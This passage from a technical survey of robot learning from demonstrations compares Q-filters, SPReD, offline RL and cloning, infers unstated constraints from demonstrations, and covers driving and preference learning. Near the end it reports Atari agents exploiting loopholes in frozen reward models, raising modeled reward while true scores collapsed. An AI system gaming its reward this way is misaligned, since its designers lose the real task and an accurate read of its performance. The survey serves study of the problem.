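Human operators can differ from the learner in both ways. Six people controlled robot arms remotely to record demonstrations for the robomimic benchmark (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*). Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. A person's next move can depend on what happened earlier or on the control device, neither of which appears in the current state. However, all 300 recordings for a task end in success, as *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) notes, so the less skilled operators mostly took longer. To get failures, Mandlekar and colleagues had one operator record two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one placing a can in its bin and the other tossing it outside the bin.

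### SPReD on eight robot tasks

SPReD scales the cloning loss by how strongly ten critics favor the demonstrated action. Its evaluation covered five tasks with a simulated arm and three with a simulated hand, all with rewards only for success. Each task had 100 demonstrations, except three-block stacking, which had 1,000.

The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs, after 10 million steps for stacking and 1 million for the other tasks. The ensemble Q-filter compares the averages of ten critics, and SPReD-E is the version of SPReD with exponential weights.

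| Task | Demonstrator | No demonstrations | Q-filter | Ensemble Q-filter | RLPD | SPReD-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 20% | 30.4% | 79.2% | 88.0% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Sliding | 53% | 4.0% | 7.2% | 10.4% | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Pick-and-place | 49% | 8.0% | 60.8% | 68.8% | 64.0% | 88.8% |
| Stacking two blocks | 100% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 14.4% | 6.4% | 92.0% |
| Stacking three blocks | 100% | 0% | 4.8% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 38.4% |
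| Turning a block in the hand | 86% | 7.2% | 76.0% | 85.6% | 1.6% | 83.2% |
| Turning an egg | 39% | 0% | 5.6% | 9.6% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Turning a pen | 37% | 0% | 20.8% | 26.4% | 0% | 28.8% |

The team also ran ten critics without demonstrations, which never got above 27.2%, and three versions of AWAC, the best of which reached 48.8% on pick-and-place and almost nothing on stacking. They explain that AWAC is meant for about a million recorded steps, while they gave it around 5,000. Its scores are therefore weak evidence about advantage weights in general.

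SPReD-P, the version with probability weights, scored 97.6% on pushing, 83.2% on pick-and-place, and 84.0% and 24.8% on the two stacking tasks. It scored 21.6% at turning the pen, below the ensemble Q-filter. The ensemble Q-filter also beat SPReD-E at turning the block, but only by 107 successes to 104, with 25 test episodes per run.

SPReD-E has a clear lead on four of the eight tasks, though the paper describes it as significantly better on seven. The paper counts results as comparable if they fall within one standard deviation of the best. By that standard, RLPD is comparable on pushing, and the ensemble Q-filter is comparable on all three hand tasks.

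The two largest gaps are on stacking, where the demonstrations never failed. The most impressive result therefore concerns making full use of good demonstrations and gives little evidence about resisting bad ones. This fits Bøhn and colleagues' finding that a Q-filter copies too little early in training. Nair and colleagues' Q-filter learner eventually stacked two blocks 99% of the time, so the 4.8% here probably reflects slow learning or a different setup rather than a limit of the filter.

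The table also measures speed more than final skill. At these step counts, SPReD-E had overtaken its demonstrator only on pushing and pick-and-place.

The team ran SPReD-P on pick-and-place with only two critics to separate the effect of soft weights from that of extra critics. It reached 77.6%, compared with 60.8% for the Q-filter and 68.8% for the ensemble Q-filter. On this one task, soft weights helped more than extra critics.

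Soft weights had a smaller advantage on five simulated walking and running robots, which receive a reward at every step. After 200,000 steps, the ensemble Q-filter scored higher than both versions of SPReD on three of them: a two-legged walker (3,576 against 3,351 for the better version), a four-legged robot (5,862 against 5,779) and a humanoid (5,066 against 4,920). The team reports that SPReD did best in longer training.

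### Worse demonstrations, fewer demonstrations and noisy rewards

The SPReD paper also varied the quality of the demonstrations on pick-and-place and pushing. The Q-filter did adequately with expert demonstrations but much worse as their quality fell. On pick-and-place with one expert episode and 99 random ones, it did worse than a learner with no demonstrations. SPReD did about equally well at every level of demonstration quality.

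This test mainly covers the mistake of copying too much, because overriding is nearly always right when nearly every demonstrated action is bad. A rule that ignored every demonstration would have beaten the Q-filter here. Testing for mistaken overrides requires a demonstrator who is often right when the critic disagrees.

SPReD still learned pick-and-place well from only 10 demonstration episodes. With 5, the ensemble Q-filter did reasonably well, but its results varied more between runs. SPReD-P did better with very few demonstrations, while SPReD-E reached higher final performance when it had more or better ones.

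In another test, the team corrupted the rewards on the pushing task, either by turning 10% of the failure rewards into success rewards or by adding random noise to them. This comes closer to the case of a mistaken critic. The Q-filter failed to learn, while SPReD still solved the task. But the relabeled copies from hindsight replay kept their correct rewards, so the critics still had one source of correct rewards. The errors were also random, so this didn't test the case in which all ten critics share the same mistake.

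### A filter that hurt and a filter that helped

TD3fG, the learner of Liu and colleagues, starts by cloning 100 demonstrations. The actor then imitates the clone's action in each state, with a weight that falls steadily from 1 to 0 while the weight on the critic's value rises from 0 to 1. In one experiment they replaced this schedule with a Q-filter that tested the clone's action instead of the recorded one. The scores are total rewards:

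| Robot | Demonstrator's average | No demonstrations | Q-filter | Fading weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 4,636 | 2,376 | 1,810 | 4,704 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,946 | 5,102 | 1,631 | 7,602 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 2,872 | 2,319 | 3,156 | 4,065 |

On two of the three robots, the filtered learner did worse than one with no demonstrations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the filter lacks a smooth transition and that the critic's early errors weakened the clone's guidance. The Ant result fits the second explanation, because the demonstrations were good and the filtered learner ended far below them. The HalfCheetah result is less clear, because the filtered learner finished close to its mediocre demonstrator, which could equally mean that it copied too much.

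The SPReD team's Q-filter did better on two of the same robots. After 200,000 steps, it scored 2,478 on Ant and 4,671 on HalfCheetah, compared with 2,028 and 3,728 without demonstrations. One difference is that the SPReD team's critic trained on the recorded actions, while TD3fG's critic learned only from the learner's own practice and was used to evaluate actions proposed by a clone. But giving the critic more demonstration data may not be enough. When Liu and colleagues added 10,000 demonstrated steps to the replay buffer of the version with the fading weight, its HalfCheetah score fell from 7,602 to 3,615.

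*Reverse to Advance* trains on reversed recordings of easier tasks and uses a critic's filter. Leaving out the filter in all six rounds of training cut the average success rate on four simulated tasks from 96.3% to 44.4%.

The drop at rod insertion from 77.5% to 50% after two rounds without the filter is based on one training seed and 40 trials. The full method scored between 70% and 80% at the same point with three seeds, so the drop is probably real. Skipping the early filter made no difference at that stage on a task with a cylinder. The early losses were temporary, probably because each round replaces the previous round's filtered data.

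Several things differ between this filter and TD3fG's:

- The *Reverse to Advance* critic estimates how promising each state is and never compares two actions, so an actor can't exploit its errors.
- It learns from the returns observed in the policy's latest attempts, including failures, instead of from its own estimates of later values.
- It finishes training before the filter uses it, while TD3fG's filter relied on an untrained critic from the start.
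- Reversed recordings contain stretches that don't work forwards, such as a poorly aligned approach, so the filter has many real errors to find.

These differences could explain the opposite results, but no experiment has varied them one at a time. The filter in *Reverse to Advance* is also designed to drop the lowest-scoring 30% of frames whatever their quality, so it would discard good actions even from a perfect demonstrator.

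### When value estimates beat plain cloning

None of SPReD's comparisons includes plain cloning, which is often hard to beat. Mandlekar and colleagues compared cloning with two methods that learn values from fixed recordings. One is batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), the method of Fujimoto and colleagues that considers only actions similar to recorded ones. The other, conservative Q-learning (CQL), lowers the values of actions outside the data. These are the success rates when the learner knows the objects' positions:

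| Recordings | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube, machine-generated | 65.3% | 70.7% | 91.3% | 64.0% |
| Moving a can, machine-generated | 64.7% | 68.7% | 75.3% | 1.3% |
| Moving a can, experienced people | 83.3% | 99.3% | 62.0% | 20.7% |
| Moving a can, inexperienced people | 56.7% | 92.0% | 29.3% | 4.0% |
| Square nut, experienced people | 58.7% | 66.0% | 32.0% | 0.7% |
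| Square nut, inexperienced people | 22.0% | 39.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Moving a can, success and failure pairs | 64.0% | 70.0% | 44.7% | 6.0% |

BCQ beat cloning on the machine-generated recordings, which came from successive checkpoints of a learning program, but lost to it every time on human recordings. The last row is the most worrying for value-based selection, because half the recordings end with the can outside the bin, which a critic should easily learn to avoid.

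Memory helped more than value estimates did. The policy with memory receives several past steps as input, which suits demonstrators whose actions depend on the past. Adding 100 recordings by inexperienced people to 100 by experienced ones raised its success with the square nut from 66.0% to 73.3%, while plain cloning's success fell from 58.7% to 46.7%. A method that combined memory with value estimates did slightly better than memory alone on the paired recordings, at 75.3%.

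Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out when value learning should win. Suppose that no attempt can return more than 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the expected shortfall from the best policy is at most

(C − 1)H/2 + SH/N for cloning, and

√(CSH/N) + CSH/N for a cautious value learner.

H is 1/(1−γ), S is the number of states and N is the number of recorded steps. C measures how well the recordings cover the best policy, and equals 1 if they come from that policy. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1.01, cloning's first term is 0.5, half the largest possible return, and more data doesn't reduce it. Both terms for the value learner shrink as N grows. These are upper limits, so a clone may do much better in practice.

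The paper proves that with perfect demonstrations (C = 1), no method can improve on cloning's guarantee without further assumptions. Value learning can still help if only a few states are critical, such as a narrow doorway in an open room. In the other states, many actions are good enough, and rewards help the learner find one quickly. Value learning has no such advantage at the narrow bridge, where every step matters.

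The experiments used CQL on simulated grasping tasks with scripted demonstrators. The last column is for the same amount of data recorded from a noisy version of the script, including failures.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer, then grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close one drawer, open another, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
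| Move an object, open a drawer, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Untuned CQL beat behavioral cloning on only one of the 11 tests with expert data. After tuning that needed no extra trials on the robot, it beat cloning on eight, some by very little. The gain was much larger with the noisy recordings, which gave the critic examples of what happens when things go wrong.

This agrees with robomimic more closely than it first appears to. In both studies, value learning did well on varied data generated by programs. On human demonstrations of hand tasks, Kumar and colleagues found that tuned CQL and cloning did about equally well, with CQL at 78.1% and cloning at 71.0% for hammering, and CQL at 79.1% and cloning at 86.3% for opening a door. Gulcehre and colleagues' navigation results follow the same pattern, with cloning losing its lead once random actions corrupted the expert's recordings.

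More recent tests support the same conclusion, though the evidence from real robots is less clear. *RetraQ* (2026) starts one simulated cube task with a clone that succeeds 8.0% of the time, and refining it with a critic on recorded data raised that to 30.7%. *AWLS* (2026) mixed clean and noisy demonstrations in equal parts on four tasks with a robot hand, and its critic weighted the clean actions 2.1 to 2.6 times as heavily as the noisy ones. But *SARM* (2025) objects that weighted cloning often assumes full knowledge of the state and a well-trained critic, and that nobody had validated those methods on long real-world tasks using cameras. *Mulligan* (2026) checked a real robot's critics and found that their values depended only weakly or unstably on the action. Such a critic may correctly rate how well an attempt is going but fail to show which of two actions is better.

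A learner that can practice can often surpass the clone, as Q2RL did on nearly every task. However, *XQCfD* notes that many learners need millions of steps just to match cloning, because an untrained critic makes them unlearn the cloned policy first. Its own experiments use only expert demonstrations.

### How often overrides are wrong

None of these benchmarks reports how often overrides were wrongful. The success rate can rise despite many wrongful overrides if the good ones matter more. The SPReD paper plots how its weights changed during training, but doesn't check whether the actions with low weights were in fact worse.

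*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) comes closest to measuring an error rate for overriding a demonstrator, but it compared only actions proposed by the learner's own policy. At each step the policy proposed four actions, the researchers tried each distinct one in a copy of the environment, and a critic rated the resulting states. The critic ranked only 57% of 195 pairs of actions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 71% for the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps in value. In 12 pairs, one action led to success in all three continuations and the other in none, and the critic ranked 11 of these correctly. The success rate was still higher when the critic chose the action (70.4%) than when a majority vote among the proposals did (56.9%). So a critic that often ranks actions wrongly can still help overall, if most of its errors concern actions of similar value.

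*CARE-VI* (2026) counts false enhancements, in which a rule replaces a base action with a worse one. On two of its three artificial test problems, one rule had a larger average gain than another but also made more of these errors. Here too, the base action was random and did not come from a demonstrator.

Other work checks the critic's values directly. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared values with observed returns on five real-robot tasks, for poor stretches of behavior in episodes where a person had stepped in. HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the value of these stretches on every task, by 0.019 to 0.114. With the proposed correction, the critic underestimated it instead, and the error was larger than HIL-SERL's on four of the five tasks. *RankQ* measured how accurately critics rank successful actions above worse ones,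 and a critic trained only with Bellman updates was the least accurate. The worse actions were artificial, though, made by adding noise or shuffling.

In a simulator, an experimenter could test the overrides directly by returning to each state where the learner overrode the demonstrator, trying both actions several times and comparing the returns. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026) already restores simulator states to test actions that critics select. The result would depend on who acts next, as at the bridge, so the experimenter would need to run the test both with the learner continuing and with the demonstrator continuing.

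Even this test would measure overrides only by their effect on reward. The main results for SPReD, TD3fG, robomimic and Kumar and colleagues' tests are all success rates or total rewards. In robomimic's can task, for example, a robot that drops the can into the bin gets the same score as one that sets it down gently. Some studies also record other things, such as collisions in Luo and colleagues' work and operator time in *Reverse to Advance*.

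## Demonstrations that carry constraints missing from the reward

Suppose a robot has to cross a garden. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, but trampling flowers does not affect the reward. The path forks at the entrance, and the robot can't turn back on either branch. The shortcut takes 4 steps over a flower bed, for an undiscounted return of 10 − 4 = 6. The demonstrator always takes the other branch, which goes around the bed in 8 steps and has a return of 2.

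At the fork, a perfect critic values the demonstrator's choice, the detour, at 2 and the other action at 6, so the Q-filter switches off the cloning loss for the detour. Further along the detour there is only one way to go, so copying the demonstrator there makes no difference. The filter therefore drops the only recorded action that shows the flower bed is off limits.

The mistake becomes more certain as the critics become more accurate. If ten critics give the shortcut an average lead of 4 with a combined deviation of 4, SPReD's probability weight for the demonstrated action is 0.16, and it falls to 0.00003 if the combined deviation is 1. The 2ε rule doesn't prevent the mistake either, because at ε = 0.5 it requires a lead of 1, which the shortcut's lead of 4 exceeds.

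Rules that depend on what the recordings contain do better here. SPIBB would never take the shortcut if the demonstrator never did, and Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent would probably not trample the flowers unless a mentor had done so first. But neither rule identifies the flowers as the reason to avoid the shortcut.

### Inferring the constraint from the detour

Constraint inference starts from the same gap of 4 and draws the opposite conclusion. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the demonstrator roughly maximizes the known reward while obeying some unknown constraints. Each permitted trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, has a probability proportional to exp(return). If the garden has only these two paths and no constraint, the probability of the detour is

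e² / (e² + e⁶) ≈ 0.018

If the flower bed is off limits, the detour is the only path, so its probability is 1. Each recorded detour is therefore about 56 times as likely with the constraint as without it, and two independent detours are about 3,100 times as likely. A designer who initially gave the constraint a one-in-a-thousand chance should give it about 5% after one detour, 76% after two and 99% after three.

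Weighted cloning uses almost the same number. The detour has an advantage of −4 relative to a policy that takes the shortcut, so at a temperature of 1 its weight is exp(−4), or about 0.018. The learner therefore nearly ignores the demonstration, even though its apparent poor quality is what makes it informative for constraint inference.

The strength of the evidence depends on how carefully the demonstrator optimizes, which the full model represents as a factor multiplying the return. Each detour favors the constraint by only 3.7 to 1 when the factor is 0.25, but by about 3,000 to 1 when it is 2.

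Real problems have many possible constraints, so Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds them one at a time:

1. List the candidates. Each forbids one state, one action or one feature, such as standing on flowers.
2. Discard any candidate that a demonstration violates.
3. For each remaining candidate, calculate what share of trajectories it would rule out if the demonstrator followed only the reward and the constraints found so far.
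4. Add the candidate that rules out the largest share, then repeat.

Ruling out a share p of the trajectories makes every demonstration 1/(1 − p) times as likely. For the flower bed, p is 0.982, which gives the factor of 56. Greedy selection doesn't always find the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that two rounds rule out at least 75% as much as the best pair would, and that any number of rounds rules out at least 63% as much as the best combination of that size.

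Without a stopping rule, the algorithm could forbid everything the demonstrator happened not to do. It therefore stops when a new constraint reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded and predicted trajectories by less than a threshold, usually 0.1. In the garden, the flower-bed constraint reduces the divergence from 4.0 to 0.

On a 9 × 9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm found most of the true constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally away from the goal, because no demonstrator would have made that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it matched the demonstrations closely by inferring many false constraints.

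Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also inferred three spurious constraints elsewhere. It doesn't allow for occasional lapses, so a single recorded walk across the flower bed would permanently remove that constraint from the list.

### Random outcomes and unknown rewards

In a windy garden, a careful demonstrator might stumble into the flowers. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to random outcomes by forbidding any action whose chance of leading to a protected state exceeds a limit, ψ. The algorithm generally sets ψ to the highest risk the demonstrator accepted. If the demonstrator walks along an edge with a 5% chance of slipping onto the flowers, ψ is 0.05, and a slip doesn't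 count against the constraint.

The test used 100 simulated demonstrations in which each move had a 10% chance of going in the wrong direction. The algorithm recovered the true constraints by the fifth round, but its sixth choice, at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, was wrong. The gains had dropped off after the fourth round, so a stopping rule might have prevented the error.

Both methods require the demonstrator's reward, which is often unknown. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) requires only that all demonstrators obey the same constraints. Their rewards can differ, as with drivers who turn in different directions and prefer different speeds. Each constraint limits the expected total of some cost, which is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights.

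Suppose one gardener averages 4 steps on the lawn and none on the gravel, and another averages 6 on the gravel and none on the lawn. If a policy averages 2 steps on the lawn and 3 on the gravel, its total against each limit is the average of the two gardeners' totals, so it must be within the limits if both gardeners are. The method, CoCoRL, treats all such mixtures as safe and looks for the best policy among them. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe, because for any policy outside it, some combination of rewards and constraints fits the demonstrations and makes that policy unsafe.

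They also prove that a fixed penalty added to the reward can't always replace a constraint. Two demonstrators can obey the same constraint while pursuing different rewards, and there may be no single penalty that explains both demonstrators' behavior.

In random grids with limits on how often the learner could visit certain cells, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, but methods that learned a penalty did not always do so, even when given the demonstrators' true rewards. In a simulated intersection, CoCoRL learned from demonstrations of left and right turns and then went straight safely, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high returns. When it couldn't find a policy inside the safe set, it fell back on a controller that stopped before the intersection and stayed there. The driving demonstrations were synthetic, and the designers had supplied the relevant features.

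### Treating better-paid actions as forbidden

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, come closest to reversing the Q-filter. They train a model of the robot's movements on the expert's demonstrations, add noise to short stretches of the expert's actions, and simulate the results. If the altered actions yield more reward than the expert's, including the estimated value of the states they lead to, the learner treats them as examples of forbidden behavior without having to carry them out.

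They prove that this is correct for a perfect expert. Suppose the altered actions earned more and broke no constraint. Following them and then taking the best permitted actions would give a permitted trajectory that earns more than the expert's. But the expert's trajectory is the best permitted one, so altered actions that earn more must break a constraint. In the garden, the shortcut's lead of 4 would prove that crossing the bed is forbidden.

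The proof assumes exact values and an optimal expert. The learner may wrongly forbid an action if the simulation overestimates its value, or forbid moving faster just because the expert is slow. Zhang and colleagues use the comparison only as a practical approximation.

The new method was tested on five simulated robots with hidden constraints and given 50,000 expert steps. The main baseline, ICSDICE, also received 200,000 steps of worse behavior that could include violations. The new method still reduced violations on all five robots, by 35% to 97%. On a four-legged robot with a blocked region, violations fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000 steps, while the return rose from 2,265 to 2,449. The return fell on three of the five robots.

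Another of their tests shows that less-than-optimal recordings can make a learned constraint inaccurate. A simpler version of the method had to find how far back a robot was allowed to go, where the true limit was −3. It estimated −2.98 for one robot but −2.05 for another, whose recordings fitted the conditions for optimal behavior less well. The second estimate is too strict, perhaps because the expert didn't go back as far as it was allowed to.

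Human recordings are harder still to learn from. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* used 40 keyboard demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. The learners could see the reward but not the safety cost, which was zero for the human demonstrator on every task. The paper's method, SafeQIL, trains a network to recognize demonstrated states and replaces the task reward with a penalty in states that look unfamiliar. It doesn't infer explicit constraints, whereas VICRL, an established method, does. Each cell after the second column gives reward and then safety cost.

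| Task | Person's reward | Reward alone | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 11.4 | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 |
| Circling within boundaries | 24.3 | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 |
| Pressing buttons | 14.1 | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 |
| Pushing an object | 7.5 | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 |

On the first three tasks, the learner trained on reward alone earned 1.4 to 2.4 times as much reward as the person. An experimenter who looked only at reward would count its departures from the person's behavior as improvements. The constraint-aware methods usually reduced the cost, but none came close to the person's combination of zero cost and solid reward on all four tasks. On the first task, VICRL had a higher cost than the learner trained on reward alone.

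### Keeping the imitation loss in driving

Designers can also leave the constraint implicit and never stop imitating. Suppose the imitation loss at the fork is −λ log p, where p is the probability of going around. The learner then maximizes

2p + 6(1 − p) + λ log p

which gives p = λ/4, up to a maximum of 1. At λ = 1 the robot still tramples the flowers 75% of the time. It always goes around only if λ is at least 4, the amount of reward the detour gives up. If the two paths had equal rewards, any positive λ would be enough. A small imitation loss can therefore preserve habits that cost nothing, such as driving on the right, but it can't preserve expensive ones. Annealing the loss to zero removes even the cheap ones' protection.

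Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, deliberately kept the reward minimal. A simulated car earns 1 for reaching its goal within eight seconds and 0 otherwise, and a crash or leaving the road ends the attempt. The reward leaves out road rules and safe distances, which the car is meant to learn from a small penalty for diverging from a policy trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving.

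When the same policy drove every car, as in training, the penalty seemed to make little difference, since about 93% of cars reached their goals with or without it. But when one learned car drove among recordings of human drivers in new scenes, it collided in 27.3% of attempts without the penalty and 14.7% with it. Some of these collisions, with both versions, happened because the recorded cars can't react. With the penalty, the car also left the road more often, in 9.3% of attempts rather than 7.0%.

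The learner still corrected many bad actions. Replaying the recorded human actions, which the researchers reconstructed from noisy vehicle positions, took cars off the road more than 12% of the time. In training scenes, cars trained with the penalty left the road 2% to 4% of the time. This fits the calculation above, since driving like a person often reduces the reward little or not at all, but leaving the road forfeits all of it, so the learner overrides the clone there.

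*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports the same pattern. Cars with and without a penalty of this kind learned to reach their goals about equally well, but those without it drove less and less like humans throughout training.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. Their reward only penalizes coming within a meter of another object or the edge of the road, so a car standing still in its lane can earn the maximum reward of zero. Their learner, BC-SAC, adds a permanent cloning loss to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). MGAIL is a pure imitation method that trains in simulation. All four learners trained on the hardest tenth of the scenarios. A failure is a collision or leaving the road.

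| Learner | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| SAC, reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

Trained on reward alone, the car made much less progress, swerved, and accelerated abruptly. In one case it slowed down in an intersection and another car hit it from behind. Adding the cloning loss recovered over half of the lost progress and made the driving more natural. BC-SAC was the safest learner in the hardest scenarios. Adding a small reward for progress helped further.

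The cloning loss didn't preserve every constraint, however. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of BC-SAC and 40 of MGAIL by cause. Seven of BC-SAC's failures came from moving into another lane, and none of MGAIL's did. They note that BC-SAC gets no reward for obeying traffic rules and has to learn them from the demonstrations. The sample is small, but it suggests that the reward sometimes outweighed a rule the human drivers followed.

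### When the demonstrator is only inefficient

Someone who never noticed the shortcut takes the same detour as someone protecting the flowers. This is a serious objection both to constraint inference and to a permanent imitation loss, which preserves bad habits along with good ones. The table gives four possible explanations for the detour and the behavior each predicts. The last column is for another part of the garden, where a 4-step and an 8-step route both avoid flowers.

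| Demonstrator | Chance of going around the bed | Chance of taking the short route elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient, no constraint | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| Efficient, avoids flowers | 1 | 0.982 |
| Indifferent to length | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always takes the long way | 1 | 0 |

The odds of 56 to 1 compare only the first two rows. Five detours favor avoiding flowers over indifference by 32 to 1, but no number of detours is evidence against the explanation that the demonstrator always takes the long way. Seeing the demonstrator take a short route once elsewhere rules out that explanation.

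Varied tasks can therefore help distinguish a constraint from general inefficiency. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a method that can combine several tasks with known rewards. The method alternates between training policies under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint to separate the states those policies visit from the expert's. Scobee and Sastry's experiment with volunteers had a similar safeguard. They estimated the reward from people walking through the same space without the obstacle, so the estimate allows for any wandering that people normally do.

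Varying the length of the detour can also distinguish a ban from a mild dislike. If the demonstrator minds trampling flowers only as much as 5 extra steps, the shortcut is worth 1 to them, slightly less than the 8-step detour. If the detour took 12 steps, it would be worth −2, and they would usually cross the bed.

Having several demonstrators helps identify constraints if their habits differ. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups recordings by the experts' apparent preferences, then learns separate reward weights for each group and constraints that all groups share. If both hurried and leisurely walkers avoid the bed, a shared constraint becomes more plausible, though a hedge may instead have hidden the shortcut from everyone.

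The choice also depends on how bad each mistake would be. An unnecessary detour lowers the return by 4. If trampling the flowers does damage equivalent to losing 100, the detour is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real constraint is above 4%. CoCoRL makes a similar choice without estimating that chance. Its safety guarantee requires demonstrators to obey the constraints but not to be efficient, so a slow demonstrator lowers its return without making it unsafe.

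### Asking, and continuing to ask

A person can also say which path is better. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a reward model on comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. The learner was a version of DQfD that kept the margin loss but got its rewards from this model, with no access to the game's score. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the true score, so Ibarz and colleagues could measure errors in the learned reward.

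With up to 6,800 comparisons, collected throughout training, the learner beat pure imitation in most of the nine games. The team then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new learners on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new learners exploited loopholes in the reward models, so their modeled reward rose dramatically while their true scores collapsed. The critic may have predicted the modeled reward accurately, but that reward no longer matched the game's score. The margin loss evidently didn't prevent this, perhaps because the loopholes lay outside the recorded states.

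Ibarz and colleagues found that exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen. When the comparisons continued, the annotator could mark down a new trick once it became common in the learner's play. Asking about the flower bed before training would similarly protect the flowers, but not anything else the robot might trample.

People also make errors in their answers. Human annotators did clearly worse than the program in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Some tried to encourage exploration by favoring clips in which the learner headed in a promising direction, but the resulting rewards trapped the learner in repetitive, useless behavior.

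The team also tried to save annotators' time by automatically labeling demonstration clips as better than the learner's early play. This helped in the three games where exploration is hardest. It hurt in Breakout because the labels rewarded the learner for playing like the human players, who hadn't used the game's best strategy of tunneling through the wall and bouncing the ball behind it.
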